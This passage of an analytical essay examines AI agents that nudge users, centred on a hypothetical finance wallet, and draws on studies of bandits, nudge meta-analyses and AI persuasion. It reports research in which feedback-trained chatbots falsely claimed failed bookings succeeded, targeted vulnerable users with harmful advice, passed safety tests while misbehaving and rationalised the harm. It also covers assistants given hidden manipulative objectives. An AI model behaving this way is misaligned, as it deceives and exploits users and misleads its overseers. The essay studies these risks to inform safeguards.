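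Tailoring could fix much of this. If the agent could identify and exclude every loser, the average gain would rise to £1.60 and nobody would lose. Suppose instead that it correctly excludes 15 of the 20 losers but wrongly excludes 8 of the 80 winners. It then nudges 72 people who gain £2 and five who lose £5, for a total gain of £119. Averaged over all 100 people, that is £1.19 each, almost double the original figure, and the number of losers falls from 20 to five.

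An agent could also use the same predictions against people. If the company received £3 of every £5 in overdraft fees and earned nothing from the people who benefited, an agent rewarded for revenue would do best by nudging those it expected to lose out. A ban on tailoring would prevent this, but 20 people would still lose out from the uniform nudge.

### Vulnerable groups and vulnerable moments

Most of the guidelines define vulnerability by group. IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* calls for extra protection for children and other vulnerable people, and Ganapini and Panai's audit includes checks on users' ages and membership of protected groups. Ganapini, Fabiano and colleagues urge extreme care when machines nudge "protected categories (e.g. children)". Such categories are easy to write into a rule, and they work fairly well for children, because everyone under a given age belongs to the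 category and leaves it on a known date.

Much of the vulnerability that a nudging agent can detect is temporary, so group labels can miss it. A 40-year-old engineer with a good salary belongs to no protected group, yet may be easy to exploit on the night after a gambling loss or in the month after a bereavement. Group labels can also cover too many people. A digital wallet that treated every customer over 70 as confused would insult most of them.

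Some existing proposals would help indirectly. If Nallur and colleagues' wallet lets users forbid investment offers after 9 p.m., users who foresee the problem can protect themselves in advance. Monitoring overdrafts would reveal harm after it occurs. None of the proposals specifies what an agent should do when its data suggest that someone is in trouble, though EU law bans some exploitation of vulnerability. A simple rule would suspend sales nudges for a fixed period after signs of distress, such as a missed rent payment. The company would have to publish the signs it uses, because otherwise it could choose ones that rarely occur.

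The guidelines also leave a gap around traits that an agent infers. IEEE's opt-in rule for data about susceptibility to nudges comes closest to filling it, and covers temporary states as well as lasting ones. But an agent could infer susceptibility from almost any data. If the rule covers grocery payments, a digital wallet can hardly operate unless every user opts in. A narrower rule, covering only data that makers collect to assess susceptibility, would miss weaknesses the agent infers from ordinary payments.

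Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues want people to be able to inspect the system's model of them. Inspection would reveal a written profile entry such as "impulsive when tired", but it would reveal little about a statistical agent that has only learned that one kind of message gets more responses at 11 p.m. To be useful, inspection would also have to cover the agent's behaviour, by showing users which messages it sends them unusually often and when.

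### Limits on what an agent may learn and use

One response is to keep knowledge of human weaknesses out of AI models. In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, the law professor Martin Skladany (2025) proposes this for AI in general. Lawmakers would ban behavioural economics and neuroscience research from training data, including work on framing, loss aversion, anchoring and herd behaviour. Skladany calls such bans "datarails", by contrast with guardrails, which restrict what a model produces. Skladany argues that nobody can foresee every way around a guardrail, whereas a company can check its training data in advance. Developers would document what they had excluded and disclose random samples of their data, and governments could pay hackers to find banned knowledge in finished models.

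Skladany accepts that a model might rediscover human weaknesses from how people communicate and that some developers would break the law, but argues that an imperfect barrier is better than none. The proposal allows exceptions for some medical, public health and educational systems.

The proposal would do little about the wallet, because it concerns research literature, not user data. The agent can learn that a Friday message produces deposits without encountering the term "present bias". A language model would also still learn a good deal about pressure and temptation from advertisements, novels and sales manuals. The ban would also have a drawback, since a model that knew nothing about framing would be worse at warning users about dark patterns or checking for them in another agent's messages. Hackenburg and colleagues' results are another reason for doubt, because some of their prompts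 based on persuasion research, such as moral reframing, worked worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

A more direct limit would restrict how agents use personal data. A digital wallet has to keep payment records, and a chat assistant has to remember a user's divorce from one message to the next, but neither needs this information to decide what to sell. The guidelines mostly cover whether a company may collect data and whether people have consented. They rarely address data that an agent may keep for one purpose but must not use for persuasion.

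Wei and colleagues' preparatory tests suggest that the distinction can matter. They asked judges whether a chatbot's replies adapted to a person's emotions. The answer was yes in 99.6% of judgements when the chatbot had sensor data and an instruction to use it, but in only 2.8% when it had the data alone. Having the data made very little difference for that chatbot without the instruction. The result may not carry over to an agent that learns from rewards, which could start using the data without an instruction if doing so increased sales.

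The rule for the wallet would therefore need a technical barrier. For instance, the part that selects nudges could have no access to chat history or gambling payments. The barrier shouldn't be complete, because the agent also needs to detect signs of distress so that it can hold back nudges. The wallet could route those signs through a separate check that can block or delay a nudge but can't choose, word or time one. An auditor could test this by adding a gambling loss to a copy of a user's record and running the agent again. The added loss could remove an investment offer, but it shouldn't cause a new one to appear at midnight.

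## The agent's goal and what it learns by trial and error

Keeping gambling payments away from the wallet's agent would not stop it from learning to send harmful messages if those messages raised the number the company chose as its reward. Nallur and colleagues ask for a distinct and measurable benefit to the person, but a learning system needs something it can measure thousands of times a day. Taps on "accept", deposits and thumbs-up ratings are easy to count, but it is much harder to tell whether a user is better off three months later.

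### How a bandit learns

A common design for an agent that learns how to nudge people is the contextual bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. The agent chooses among prompts as a gambler chooses among machines with unknown payouts, and has to decide how long to keep testing them before settling on one. A contextual bandit also takes circumstances into account, because the prompt that works best on payday may work poorly the day before the rent is due.

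HeartSteps, a research app that encourages people to walk, uses such a bandit. According to *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026), whenever the app could send a suggestion, the algorithm uses the time of day, the weather and the person's recent activity to set the probability of sending one. The probability is based on its current estimate of when that person is most receptive, which it updates as responses come in.

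The wallet's agent would do the same with its prompts. If a user got paid two days ago and ignored the last two messages, the agent would pick the prompt with the highest expected reward for that situation. It would then record a reward of perhaps 1 if the user accepted and 0 otherwise, and update its estimate of that prompt's reward.

The agent must also sometimes try a prompt that looks worse than the current best, which engineers call exploration. Otherwise, if the first ten users to see a good prompt happened to refuse it, the agent might never show it again. The simplest method, epsilon-greedy, makes a fixed share of choices at random. HeartSteps uses Thompson sampling, which tries an option more often while its effect is uncertain and less often as evidence against it accumulates.

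### Rewarding the wrong number

Suppose the wallet has three prompts, and users can refuse any of them without penalty. The third prompt gets many users to invest in the fund, but investing leaves some of them short of cash, and they pay more in overdraft fees than they earn.

| Prompt | Users who accept | Average value to the user of accepting, after 90 days | Expected benefit per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
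| Move spare cash to a better savings rate | 30% | £4 | £1.20 |
| Round up payments | 45% | £3 | £1.35 |
| Lock £50 into a fund | 60% | −£2 | −£1.20 |

If the agent is rewarded for acceptance, it will settle on the fund, because its estimates of the three prompts' acceptance rates will approach 30%, 45% and 60%, and the fund's is the highest. If it then shows the prompt with the highest estimate 80% of the time and otherwise picks at random from all three, about 867 of 1,000 prompts will be for the fund. Users will accept 570 of the 1,000 and lose £870 between them.

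If the reward is the value to the user after 90 days, the same algorithm will settle on rounding up. Users will accept only 450 out of 1,000 prompts, but they will gain £1,170. A manager who saw only acceptance rates would conclude that the first agent was much better.

The second agent learns nothing for the first 90 days. If it sent 1,000 random prompts a day during that time, 30,000 of them would be for the fund, and those would cost users £36,000. The company could instead show each prompt to 1,000 users on the first day and then send nothing until the results came in, which would reduce the cost of the fund prompts to £1,200.

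That test would be more than large enough to show that the fund loses money. If every acceptance were worth exactly the average, a few dozen users per prompt would be enough, whereas telling the two good prompts apart would take about 2,000 users per prompt, because they differ by only 15p. Real outcomes vary more, so both numbers would be higher. Still, a company can usually rule out a very harmful prompt long before it knows which good prompt is best, so the agent's need for more data is little excuse for skipping the test.

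Measuring the outcome at ninety days is also a choice. A fund that looks bad after three months might pay off in ten years, and a savings account that looks good might cut its rate after six months. The company could use earlier signals, such as overdraft fees in the first two weeks, but these are stand-ins for the user's benefit too. An agent trained to avoid early overdrafts might learn to favour products whose costs come later.

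### Learned nudges in the field

Exercise apps have provided much of the field evidence. In *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)*, Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2025) tested a bandit algorithm on Fitbit users in the United States who said they walked fewer than 8,000 steps a day. They randomly assigned 13,463 people to four groups for 60 days. The first group got no nudges, the second got a random message each day, and the third got messages matched to their answers to a survey about what kept them from exercising. For the fourth group, the bandit chose one of six message themes and either morning or afternoon delivery.

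All the messages came from the same bank of 155 prewritten nudges. The bandit's reward was the change in a person's steps over the 24 hours after the message, compared with that person's usual pattern. The bandit followed its best estimate 70% or 80% of the time and chose at random otherwise.

After one month, the bandit's group had increased its daily steps by 296 more than the group without nudges, 218 more than the random group and 238 more than the survey group. After two months, its lead over the group without nudges was 210 steps. Its leads over the random and survey groups had shrunk to 147 and 135 steps and were no longer statistically significant. The *Journal of Medical Internet Research* accepted the study in August 2026. In the new abstract, Lee and colleagues write that the adaptive approach outperformed static rules, but the results support this claim well only for the first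 month.

The survey group's result suggests that a questionnaire may be a poor way to personalise nudges. The group's messages did no better than random ones, partly because some assumed that people had stairs or sidewalks nearby. The bandit relied on what people did and gradually moved towards messages about their ability to exercise, which users also rated more favourably.

The trial also shows why a learning agent needs a comparison group. People who got no nudges walked about 430 more steps a day in the first month than the average before the trial. A company that nudged everyone would probably have credited its agent with that increase. Satisfaction surveys can also mislead. In the group without nudges, 48.9% of those who answered the exit survey said they would recommend the nudges to friends or family.

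PEARL's main outcome, daily steps, was nearly the same as the bandit's reward, so the trial is good evidence that an agent can increase what its makers reward, at least for a while, but weak evidence about people's wider welfare. The analysis covered 7,711 people and required usable step data from every month, so it left out anyone who had stopped wearing the device. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that missing responses may mean people have given up on a system, and that lasting health is a separate question from short-term rewards. But annoyance with the messages does not seem to have driven many people out of PEARL, since withdrawals were highest in the group that received none.

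*NudgeRank* (2024), a larger study with a simpler design, reports that 84,764 users of a health app who received daily personalised nudges for 12 weeks took 6.17% more steps than users who received none. No group received random nudges, so it is unclear how much the personalisation added. People who opened at least three nudges also walked much more than those who opened none, but this may be because active people open more nudges.

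Nobody yet knows how long such gains last. According to *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025), the effect of HeartSteps prompts faded, but another app, MyBehavior, had longer-lasting results.

Walking is also an easy case, because for most people who walk little, taking more steps is close to a benefit in itself. The PEARL bandit could send only messages that behavioural experts had written or checked. An agent that sells financial products is rewarded for something further from the user's interests, and if it writes its own messages, it has many more ways to increase its reward.

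### Whether nudges work at all

PEARL's random and survey-based nudges had no detectable effect on steps compared with sending nothing. This fits a wider dispute about how well nudges work. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) describes a 2022 meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues, which combined 447 effect sizes from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. That would be large for such a cheap method.

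The average is probably far too high, because researchers are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, using models that estimate how many weak or negative results are missing. The average fell to 0.04, or to 0.11 when they used only the most precise estimate from each study. Despite the title, the evidence from the full data was about equally compatible with a small average effect and with none. According to Dung (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, Mertens and colleagues replied to their critics without disputing any of the main objections.

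Government trials give a somewhat better picture of how well nudges work. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, collected all 126 trials by two large nudge units in the United States, covering 23 million people. The average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in trials published in academic journals and by 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication in journals, which small studies made worse.

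Even 1.4 points may be slightly too high. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2024) found suggestive but inconclusive signs that the units had under-reported results in which a nudge backfired. A record of every trial doesn't solve this, because researchers can still choose which outcomes to report. Maier and colleagues compared 32 analysis plans with final reports, and 28 of the plans did not specify a sample size.

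Data Colada, a blog on research methods, argues that both the original average and the corrected ones are meaningless because the studies are too different to combine. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) make a related point in the title of their paper, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*. A default for organ donors and a rearranged salad bar have little in common, so a few nudges could work very well even if the average effect is near zero.

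This is the best argument for a learning agent, since a bandit is designed to find the few nudges that work. But the agent can also mistake luck for success. Suppose the wallet tests 50 prompts on 100 users each, and every prompt has a true acceptance rate of 30%. By chance alone, the best-looking prompt will typically show about 40%. The agent will correct the mistake as it sends that prompt to more people, but a company that announced the 40% figure would repeat the journals' error. Human researchers have had the same trouble, and *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses that found no reliable way to predict where nudges succeed.

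The evidence on money is particularly discouraging for the wallet. In the reanalysis by Maier and colleagues, finance was the only area with strong evidence of no average effect and no sign that some nudges did better than others. Research on messages about what other people do, which the wallet might use to compare savers, also shows signs of publication bias. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* combined health studies and found that the less precise ones reported positive effects too often. These studies mostly tested nudges fixed in advance, so an agent that adapts might do better, but given these results, the company that sells one should have to show that it does.

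Dung argues that weak effects also count against nudging, because its benefits shrink while some objections to it, such as a lack of transparency, stay as strong. One could reply that a weak nudge also threatens autonomy less. Dung accepts that some objections might weaken in this way but denies that the harms generally shrink in proportion to the benefits. The wallet case supports Dung's view, because the company has to monitor the user's account whether or not the nudges work, and that monitoring is harder to justify if it leads only one or two more people in a hundred to save.

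### Manipulation learned from approval

An agent can also learn from ratings, such as a thumbs-up button under each message. Ratings seem a sensible way to measure benefit because users know things about their own lives that payment data don't show. But ratings also give the agent a reason to influence the person who gives them.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when developers train chatbots on such ratings. They had a small language model, which its maker had already trained to be safe, talk to users simulated by other language models. After each round of conversations, they trained it towards replies that got a thumbs up and away from those that got a thumbs down.

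In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket for a user, but the booking tool failed. Users tended to respond badly to news of an error, and within a few rounds the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip might be a bad idea. In another setting, the chatbot learned to encourage users who described temptations such as drug use, because those users rewarded encouragement.

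Williams and colleagues repeated the second experiment with a more realistic mix of users, only 2% of whom rewarded bad advice. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The personalisation worked as designed, since no other policy would have earned as many thumbs up. In a wallet with a million users, 2% would be 20,000 people.

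The usual safeguards did not work well. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but this barely reduced the harmful behaviour. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was. They also had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot no longer lied but discouraged users from booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly missed the problem, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no worse than the original.

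When Williams and colleagues asked the model to write out its reasoning, it usually justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. A wallet company that asked its agent to explain a message might therefore get a reassuring answer even if the message was harmful.

The experiment's users were simulated, and the researchers chose to make some of them vulnerable, so the 2% is an assumption, not an estimate of how many real people would reward bad advice. Most of the results come from one small model, although the behaviour also appeared in models up to about three times its size. Williams and colleagues argue that the exact share of vulnerable users matters little, because the targeting showed few signs of fading as that group got smaller. They also point to a study by Wen and colleagues, in which models that learned from human feedback misled real people about whether the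 models' answers were correct.

PEARL handled ratings more cautiously. Its bandit could use thumbs-up data to predict which message would work, but its reward was steps, and the ratings had little influence on its choices. Flattery alone can't easily inflate a step count. A wallet's developers could similarly let the agent use ratings as an input, base its reward on fees and savings, and investigate any sudden rise in ratings.

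### When the nudge changes what people want

Measuring benefit also requires deciding whose judgement counts, and the user's own judgement may change. Suppose a user installs the wallet to save for a flat. After a year of messages about savings streaks, they check their balance several times a day and have stopped going out with friends. The wallet has made their life worse by the standards they had when they signed up, but if asked now, they might say they have never felt more in control.

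Counting only the earlier preferences would protect people from an agent that changes their preferences to suit itself, but it would rule out good changes. Many people, for example, start exercising reluctantly and come to enjoy it. Counting only the later preferences would reward an agent for making people easy to please. An expert could define the benefit instead, but the same result can affect people's welfare in different ways. In Dung's example, a nudge towards healthier meals may leave people eating food they like less.

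Ordinary nudges may not change people's wants very much. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, whether a nudge works depends on whether the person already wanted the option. This is more reassuring about a single prompt than about an agent that stays with someone for years. Williams and colleagues include people's changeable preferences among the weaknesses that training on feedback can exploit.

How far ahead the agent plans also matters. A bandit treats each nudge as a separate decision, so it isn't rewarded for changing a person today to get a better response next month, though it may do so by accident. An agent that maximises results over a whole year can be rewarded for this. If its reward is a user's satisfaction at the end of the year, changing what satisfies them may be the easiest way to increase it. Planning further ahead would therefore help the wallet avoid the harmful fund, but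 it would also make this kind of manipulation more rewarding. When Williams and colleagues tried to train their chatbots over up to ten steps, the training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much, but they expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

The wallet could ask users about their goals at the start and again after a month with the nudges switched off. A change that users endorsed both times could fairly safely be counted as a benefit. If users endorsed a change only afterwards, the company could compare them with similar users who never got the nudges. If the nudged group's goals had moved towards the company's products and the other group's had not, the agent would be a likely cause. Such surveys miss many people, though. Nearly all of PEARL's participants answered its opening questions about motivation and barriers, but only about a quarter answered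 them again at the end.

### Rewards, experiments and late harm in the guidelines

The guidelines cover what a nudge is for and whether it helps, but contain much less about the reward the agent will pursue. In their questions to the wallet's makers, Nallur and colleagues never ask what its learning algorithm is rewarded for. A better rule would require the company to write down the reward, list the ways it could rise while users become worse off, and track at least one measure of harm not used in training. For the wallet, that measure could be overdraft fees after 90 days.

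The second gap concerns experiments on users. An agent explores by sending some people nudges with a lower estimated reward. PEARL's participants had joined a study, whereas a commercial agent may experiment on its customers for as long as it runs. Suppose the earlier agent, which has correctly learned to favour rounding up, sent a million prompts a day and kept choosing a fifth of them at random. About 67,000 would still be for the fund, and they would cost users £80,000 a day. Simple epsilon-greedy algorithms keep trying bad options indefinitely unless an engineer removes those options.

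*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* recommends that developers report the randomisation odds, the conditions under which the system may send a message and the limits on how much it may burden people. Guidelines for nudging agents could adopt this advice with few changes. They could also forbid exploration when a mistake would be expensive or hard to reverse. Under such a rule, an agent could try different hours for a savings reminder, which is fairly harmless, but not different ways to sell a ten-year investment.

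Nallur and colleagues also worry about harm that appears late. One way to limit it is to show a new prompt to only a small group until its effects have had time to appear. Companies would dislike the wait, and if the effects take 90 days to appear, a useful prompt would reach most people three months late. That delay seems acceptable for a new investment offer but not for an overdraft warning, whose benefit shows up within days.

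Reviews after launch need to account for how quickly an agent changes. PEARL's system started a new run at midnight and chose each person's next message by 5 a.m., and the themes it used most shifted over the trial. A launch-day review of such a system is soon out of date. Nallur and colleagues require continuous monitoring, which is the right response, but a company also needs to know what to look for. It could permanently keep a small comparison group of users who get no sales nudges, save a copy of the agent each month, and require a new review whenever the mix of messages changes by more than a set amount.

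Reviewers who read a random sample of messages can easily miss rare manipulation. If the agent manipulates 2% of users, a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has an 87% chance of seeing at least one manipulated user. If it manipulates 0.1%, the chance is only about 10%, and the reviewer still has to recognise the manipulation. Reviewers would find more by starting with users who have complained or gone overdrawn. They could also copy a method from Williams and colleagues, who gave the chatbot two nearly identical users, one gullible and one independent, and compared its replies.

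### Ethics checks inside the software

Monitoring finds harm after users have received the message. *Designing Adaptive Digital Nudging Systems with LLM-Driven Reasoning* (Santilli, Alipour and Moghaddam, 2026) proposes checking each nudge before it goes out. The design first collects data about the user, such as clicks, hesitation and facial expressions. It then estimates whether the person is thinking quickly or carefully, how ready they are to change their behaviour and how much attention they can spare. Finally, it picks a nudging strategy and writes a message.

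An ethics module separate from this process intercepts every message, so engineers can design the part that writes nudges mainly to make them effective. The separation is a good idea because engineers can test the module on its own and nobody has to trust the agent to restrain itself. One of the software architects who reviewed the design praised it for this reason.

The working version is less strict than the design. Santilli and colleagues built a dashboard that encourages people to save energy at home and relies mainly on OpenAI's language models. Its ethics module adds instructions to the models' prompts to follow EU law and avoid manipulative strategies, and its fairness module adds similar instructions against discrimination. These instructions guide the model that writes the nudge, rather than providing a separate check on each nudge before it goes out.

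In the evaluation, 13 software architects studied the design documents and rated how well the design met its requirements, giving it an average of 4.62 out of 5. Then 15 people, most of them under 35, used the dashboard for 20 to 30 minutes each. On average, they rated the nudges 4.73 out of 5 for being helpful and appropriate, and the explanations 4.27. Average happiness, measured by software that reads facial expressions, was higher after the nudges than before, but it rose only from 0.00017 to 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1. There was no control group, and Santilli and colleagues acknowledge that the novelty of the system may explain the results.

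These figures measure whether people liked the design and the messages. The evaluation did not test whether anyone used less energy. Williams and colleagues' chatbots also got excellent ratings, so high ratings can't show that nudges are ethical. On ethics, Santilli and colleagues checked only that the module did not block nudges that complied with the rules, and a module that approved everything would have passed. They did not report testing whether it would block a manipulative nudge.

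That test would take little effort to run. A company could write several hundred bad nudges, including midnight fund offers and false claims of urgency, mix them with acceptable ones, and count how often the check misses a bad nudge or flags an acceptable one. It would have to repeat the test after every model update because, as another of the architects worried, an update could change how the system classifies people. It should also keep some test cases out of the agent's training. Otherwise the agent may learn what the check catches and find subtler messages that get through, as the booking chatbot did.

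## Persuasion in conversation and AI companies' rules against manipulation

A filter like the one Santilli and colleagues propose suits notifications, which are short and make sense on their own. A chat assistant is harder to check. It writes a new reply each time, the user chooses much of the subject matter, and a remark in the fifth reply may mislead only because of something in the second.

### Nudges without a menu

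Nallur and colleagues require a nudge to leave all existing options available. An auditor can test this on the wallet's investment screen by counting the funds, but a conversation may not include a list of options to count.

Suppose a user has €200 to spare and owes €900 on a credit card that charges 22% interest a year. They ask the wallet's chat assistant whether to put the money into a fund with an expected return of 5%. The fund would earn about €10 over a year, while paying off €200 of the debt would save about €44. The assistant has access to the card payments, so it could point this out.

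| What the assistant replies | What kind of influence it is |
|---|---|
| It compares the €44 with the €10 and asks whether the user will need the cash soon | Advice, because the user gets reasons they can check |
| It makes the same comparison, puts the card first and offers to pay the €200 on Friday unless the user objects | Advice plus a nudge, through the order and the default |
| It describes the fund accurately and doesn't mention the card | A nudge by omission, and manipulation if the aim was to keep the debt out of the user's mind |
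| It praises the user's discipline and adds that people who hesitate usually waste the money | Manipulation on most definitions, because it plays on pride and worry and gives no reason to prefer the fund |
| It claims that the offer ends tonight, which is false | Deception, and manipulation on nearly any definition |

The reply that leaves out the card is the hardest to judge. Every sentence in it is true, and the user can still pay off the card at any time. A human adviser might give the same reply carelessly, having forgotten about the debt, or manipulatively, to earn a commission. With an AI assistant, a reviewer has to check the company's instructions and the reward used in training as well as the reply.

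A rule for conversation could require the assistant to mention any clearly better alternative it has the data to identify, even if the company earns nothing from it. This would be more useful than a rule about keeping options open, but it would also give the assistant more influence, because the assistant would have to judge which alternatives are clearly better.

The rules should also cover an assistant's tone. Nallur and colleagues say that people should be able to refuse a nudge without penalty. On a screen, this means "Not now" is as easy to press as "Save". In a chat, the assistant could penalize refusal by becoming curt after it and warm after an acceptance. A company could check for this by comparing the assistant's replies after refusals with those after acceptances.

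A chatbot's tone is a design decision, even though its developers don't write each sentence. In March 2026, OpenAI announced in its *Model Release Notes* that an update to one of ChatGPT's models had reduced teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…". A single update like this changes the tone of a very large number of conversations at once.

### Spoken nudges and hidden aims

Researchers have tested spoken nudges with fairly simple machines. For *Linguistic Nudges and Verbal Interaction with Robots, Smart-Speakers, and Humans*, Kalashnikova, Vasilescu and Devillers (2024) recruited 98 French speakers through a cultural association in Paris. Participants rated how willing they were to adopt seven habits, such as buying an electric car or French green beans. Each then talked to a humanoid robot, a smart speaker or a member of the research team. All three used the same script to encourage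 or discourage the habits and ask for the ratings again.

People who talked to a human changed their answers significantly on four of the seven questions. Those who talked to the robot did so on two, as did those who talked to the smart speaker. This is weak evidence that people nudge better than machines, because the groups were unbalanced and the researchers tested each speaker's effect separately instead of comparing the speakers directly. An earlier experiment with children had suggested the opposite.

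The script also shows how loosely people use the word "nudge" for speech. One of its nudges was the claim that French soil is unsuitable for green beans, so farmers need many pesticides that can cause health problems. Most people would call that an argument, and a bad one if the facts are wrong. Several of the other nudges came from a category that the researchers labelled "deceive".

A language model doesn't need a script, and it can also pursue an aim that the user doesn't know about. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested this with 233 people and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each participant worked through three imaginary situations, either purchases or emotional problems such as a quarrel with a friend. In one purchase, the options were four unbranded fitness trackers. One met the stated needs and budget, one showed signs of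 being a scam, one was too expensive, and one was cheap at first but required a subscription. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an assistant for at least ten turns.

One version of the assistant had instructions to help. A second had a hidden target and earned 100 points for steering the person to one specific harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the best option. A third had the same target and a list of manipulation techniques from psychology.

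For purchases, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the second assistant, 59.6% with the third and 28.3% with the helpful one. (The abstract gives 62.3% for the second assistant and 35.8% for the helpful one.) In the emotional situations, the rates were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%, respectively.

The list of techniques therefore added almost nothing, and Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to do harm. That goes slightly too far, because the second assistant was also instructed to consider the weaknesses associated with each person's personality. A more ordinary instruction, such as "promote our fund", might do less harm. Nobody spent real money, and people may give up a preference for an imaginary tracker quite easily. But those with the helpful assistant faced the same imaginary choices, so the difference between the groups is still informative.

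Satisfaction surveys would have given a company little reason to worry about the second and third assistants. When making purchases, 86.8% of participants found the second assistant helpful and 78.9% the third, compared with 97.5% for the honest one. Only 13.2% and 28.9%, respectively, mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, though nobody had asked them to look for one.

### AI against human persuaders

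For a while, the pooled evidence suggested that AI persuades about as well as people do. Hölbling and colleagues combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference in persuasiveness of 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Results varied widely between studies. The search ended in May 2025, so the newest model included was Claude 3.7. Several estimates came from GPT-3, and more than half were for a single written message, not a conversation.

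Newer models are much more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who rated their agreement with a policy before and after a text chat. The human persuaders included 56 top competitive debaters, who had each reached at least the semifinals of a big international tournament. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. On a 100-point scale, AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and members of the public by 8.2.

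The reason seems to be how much the AI wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it lost its lead over debaters who had since trained against it, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. Across persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People could also barely detect falsehoods, since the share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation with their sense that the other side had made things up.

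Guidelines based on which bias a nudge exploits don't easily cover an assistant that sends a customer ten facts about a fund in a second. The assistant doesn't clearly exploit any of the usual biases, but the customer can't check the facts at that speed. Limiting the length of sales replies would probably help, though it would also cut useful explanations. The wallet company could instead require a source for every factual claim and have software check the claim against the source before the reply appears.

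The advantage held for donations as well as opinions. In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had collected for the charity for seven years raised it by 6.6 pence. The sums were small, so the result may not apply to larger decisions, such as what someone does with their savings.

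Among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is less comforting in finance than in politics, because a user who, after a ten-minute chat, locks money away for ten years is still bound by that decision long after the enthusiasm has gone.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

These people had all agreed to discuss a topic the researchers chose. In everyday use, a chatbot has to wait for a relevant topic to come up or risk seeming odd by raising it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion under those conditions.

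Researchers built a general-purpose chatbot, and 3,160 registered voters from three US states used it for four weeks before the experiment started. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally and at most once per conversation. Everyone else used the ordinary version. At the end, some of this second group had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

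Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes/no version of one question, covert argument shifted answers by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The interval around the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the covert arguments may have had no effect on that question.

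One reason is that the chatbot rarely had an opening to raise basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it do so, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But this explains only part of the gap. For people who did encounter the arguments, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words compared with 212 in the open chat, and their effect may have worn off before the final survey.

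Weekly surveys also showed no growing shift in people's views. People whose earlier chats suggested more openings for arguments received over twice as many, but their views moved no further than other people's. This is good evidence against the fear that a general chatbot could slowly change its users' politics through passing remarks. But the study covered one issue over two months, and the chatbot followed written instructions rather than being specially trained to persuade, so a determined company might achieve more.

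The result is much less reassuring about the wallet. Everyday questions about money and work made up only 4.5% of conversations on the general chatbot, but they would make up nearly all of the wallet's, so its assistant would almost always have a chance to influence the user. In a side experiment that matches the wallet more closely, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave either a balanced or a favourable assessment. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. A hidden slant can therefore have a moderate effect when the user is already discussing the subject. The wallet's assistant also doesn't need to change anyone's general outlook, because it earns its commission if the user agrees once.

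Velez and colleagues argue that secret persuasion has a commercial cost because users notice it. People in the covert group rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, but the differences were under 0.15 points on five-point scales. They also used it about as much as everyone else during the experiment. A company might well accept effects this small.

They also suggest that outside auditors could detect hidden persuasion by sending a chatbot the same questions over time and watching for a change. This would work well for a chatbot that favours one side, but this chatbot argued against whatever each user believed. An auditor who averaged its replies across users might find the arguments for and against roughly balanced, so the audit would need test accounts with opposite views, much as Williams and colleagues compared a gullible user with an independent one.

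### What AI companies forbid

The wallet company would probably rent its language model from another firm, and that firm's rules would then apply to the assistant. These rules affect the assistant's behavior more directly than the advisory guidelines do, because the firm trains the model to follow them.

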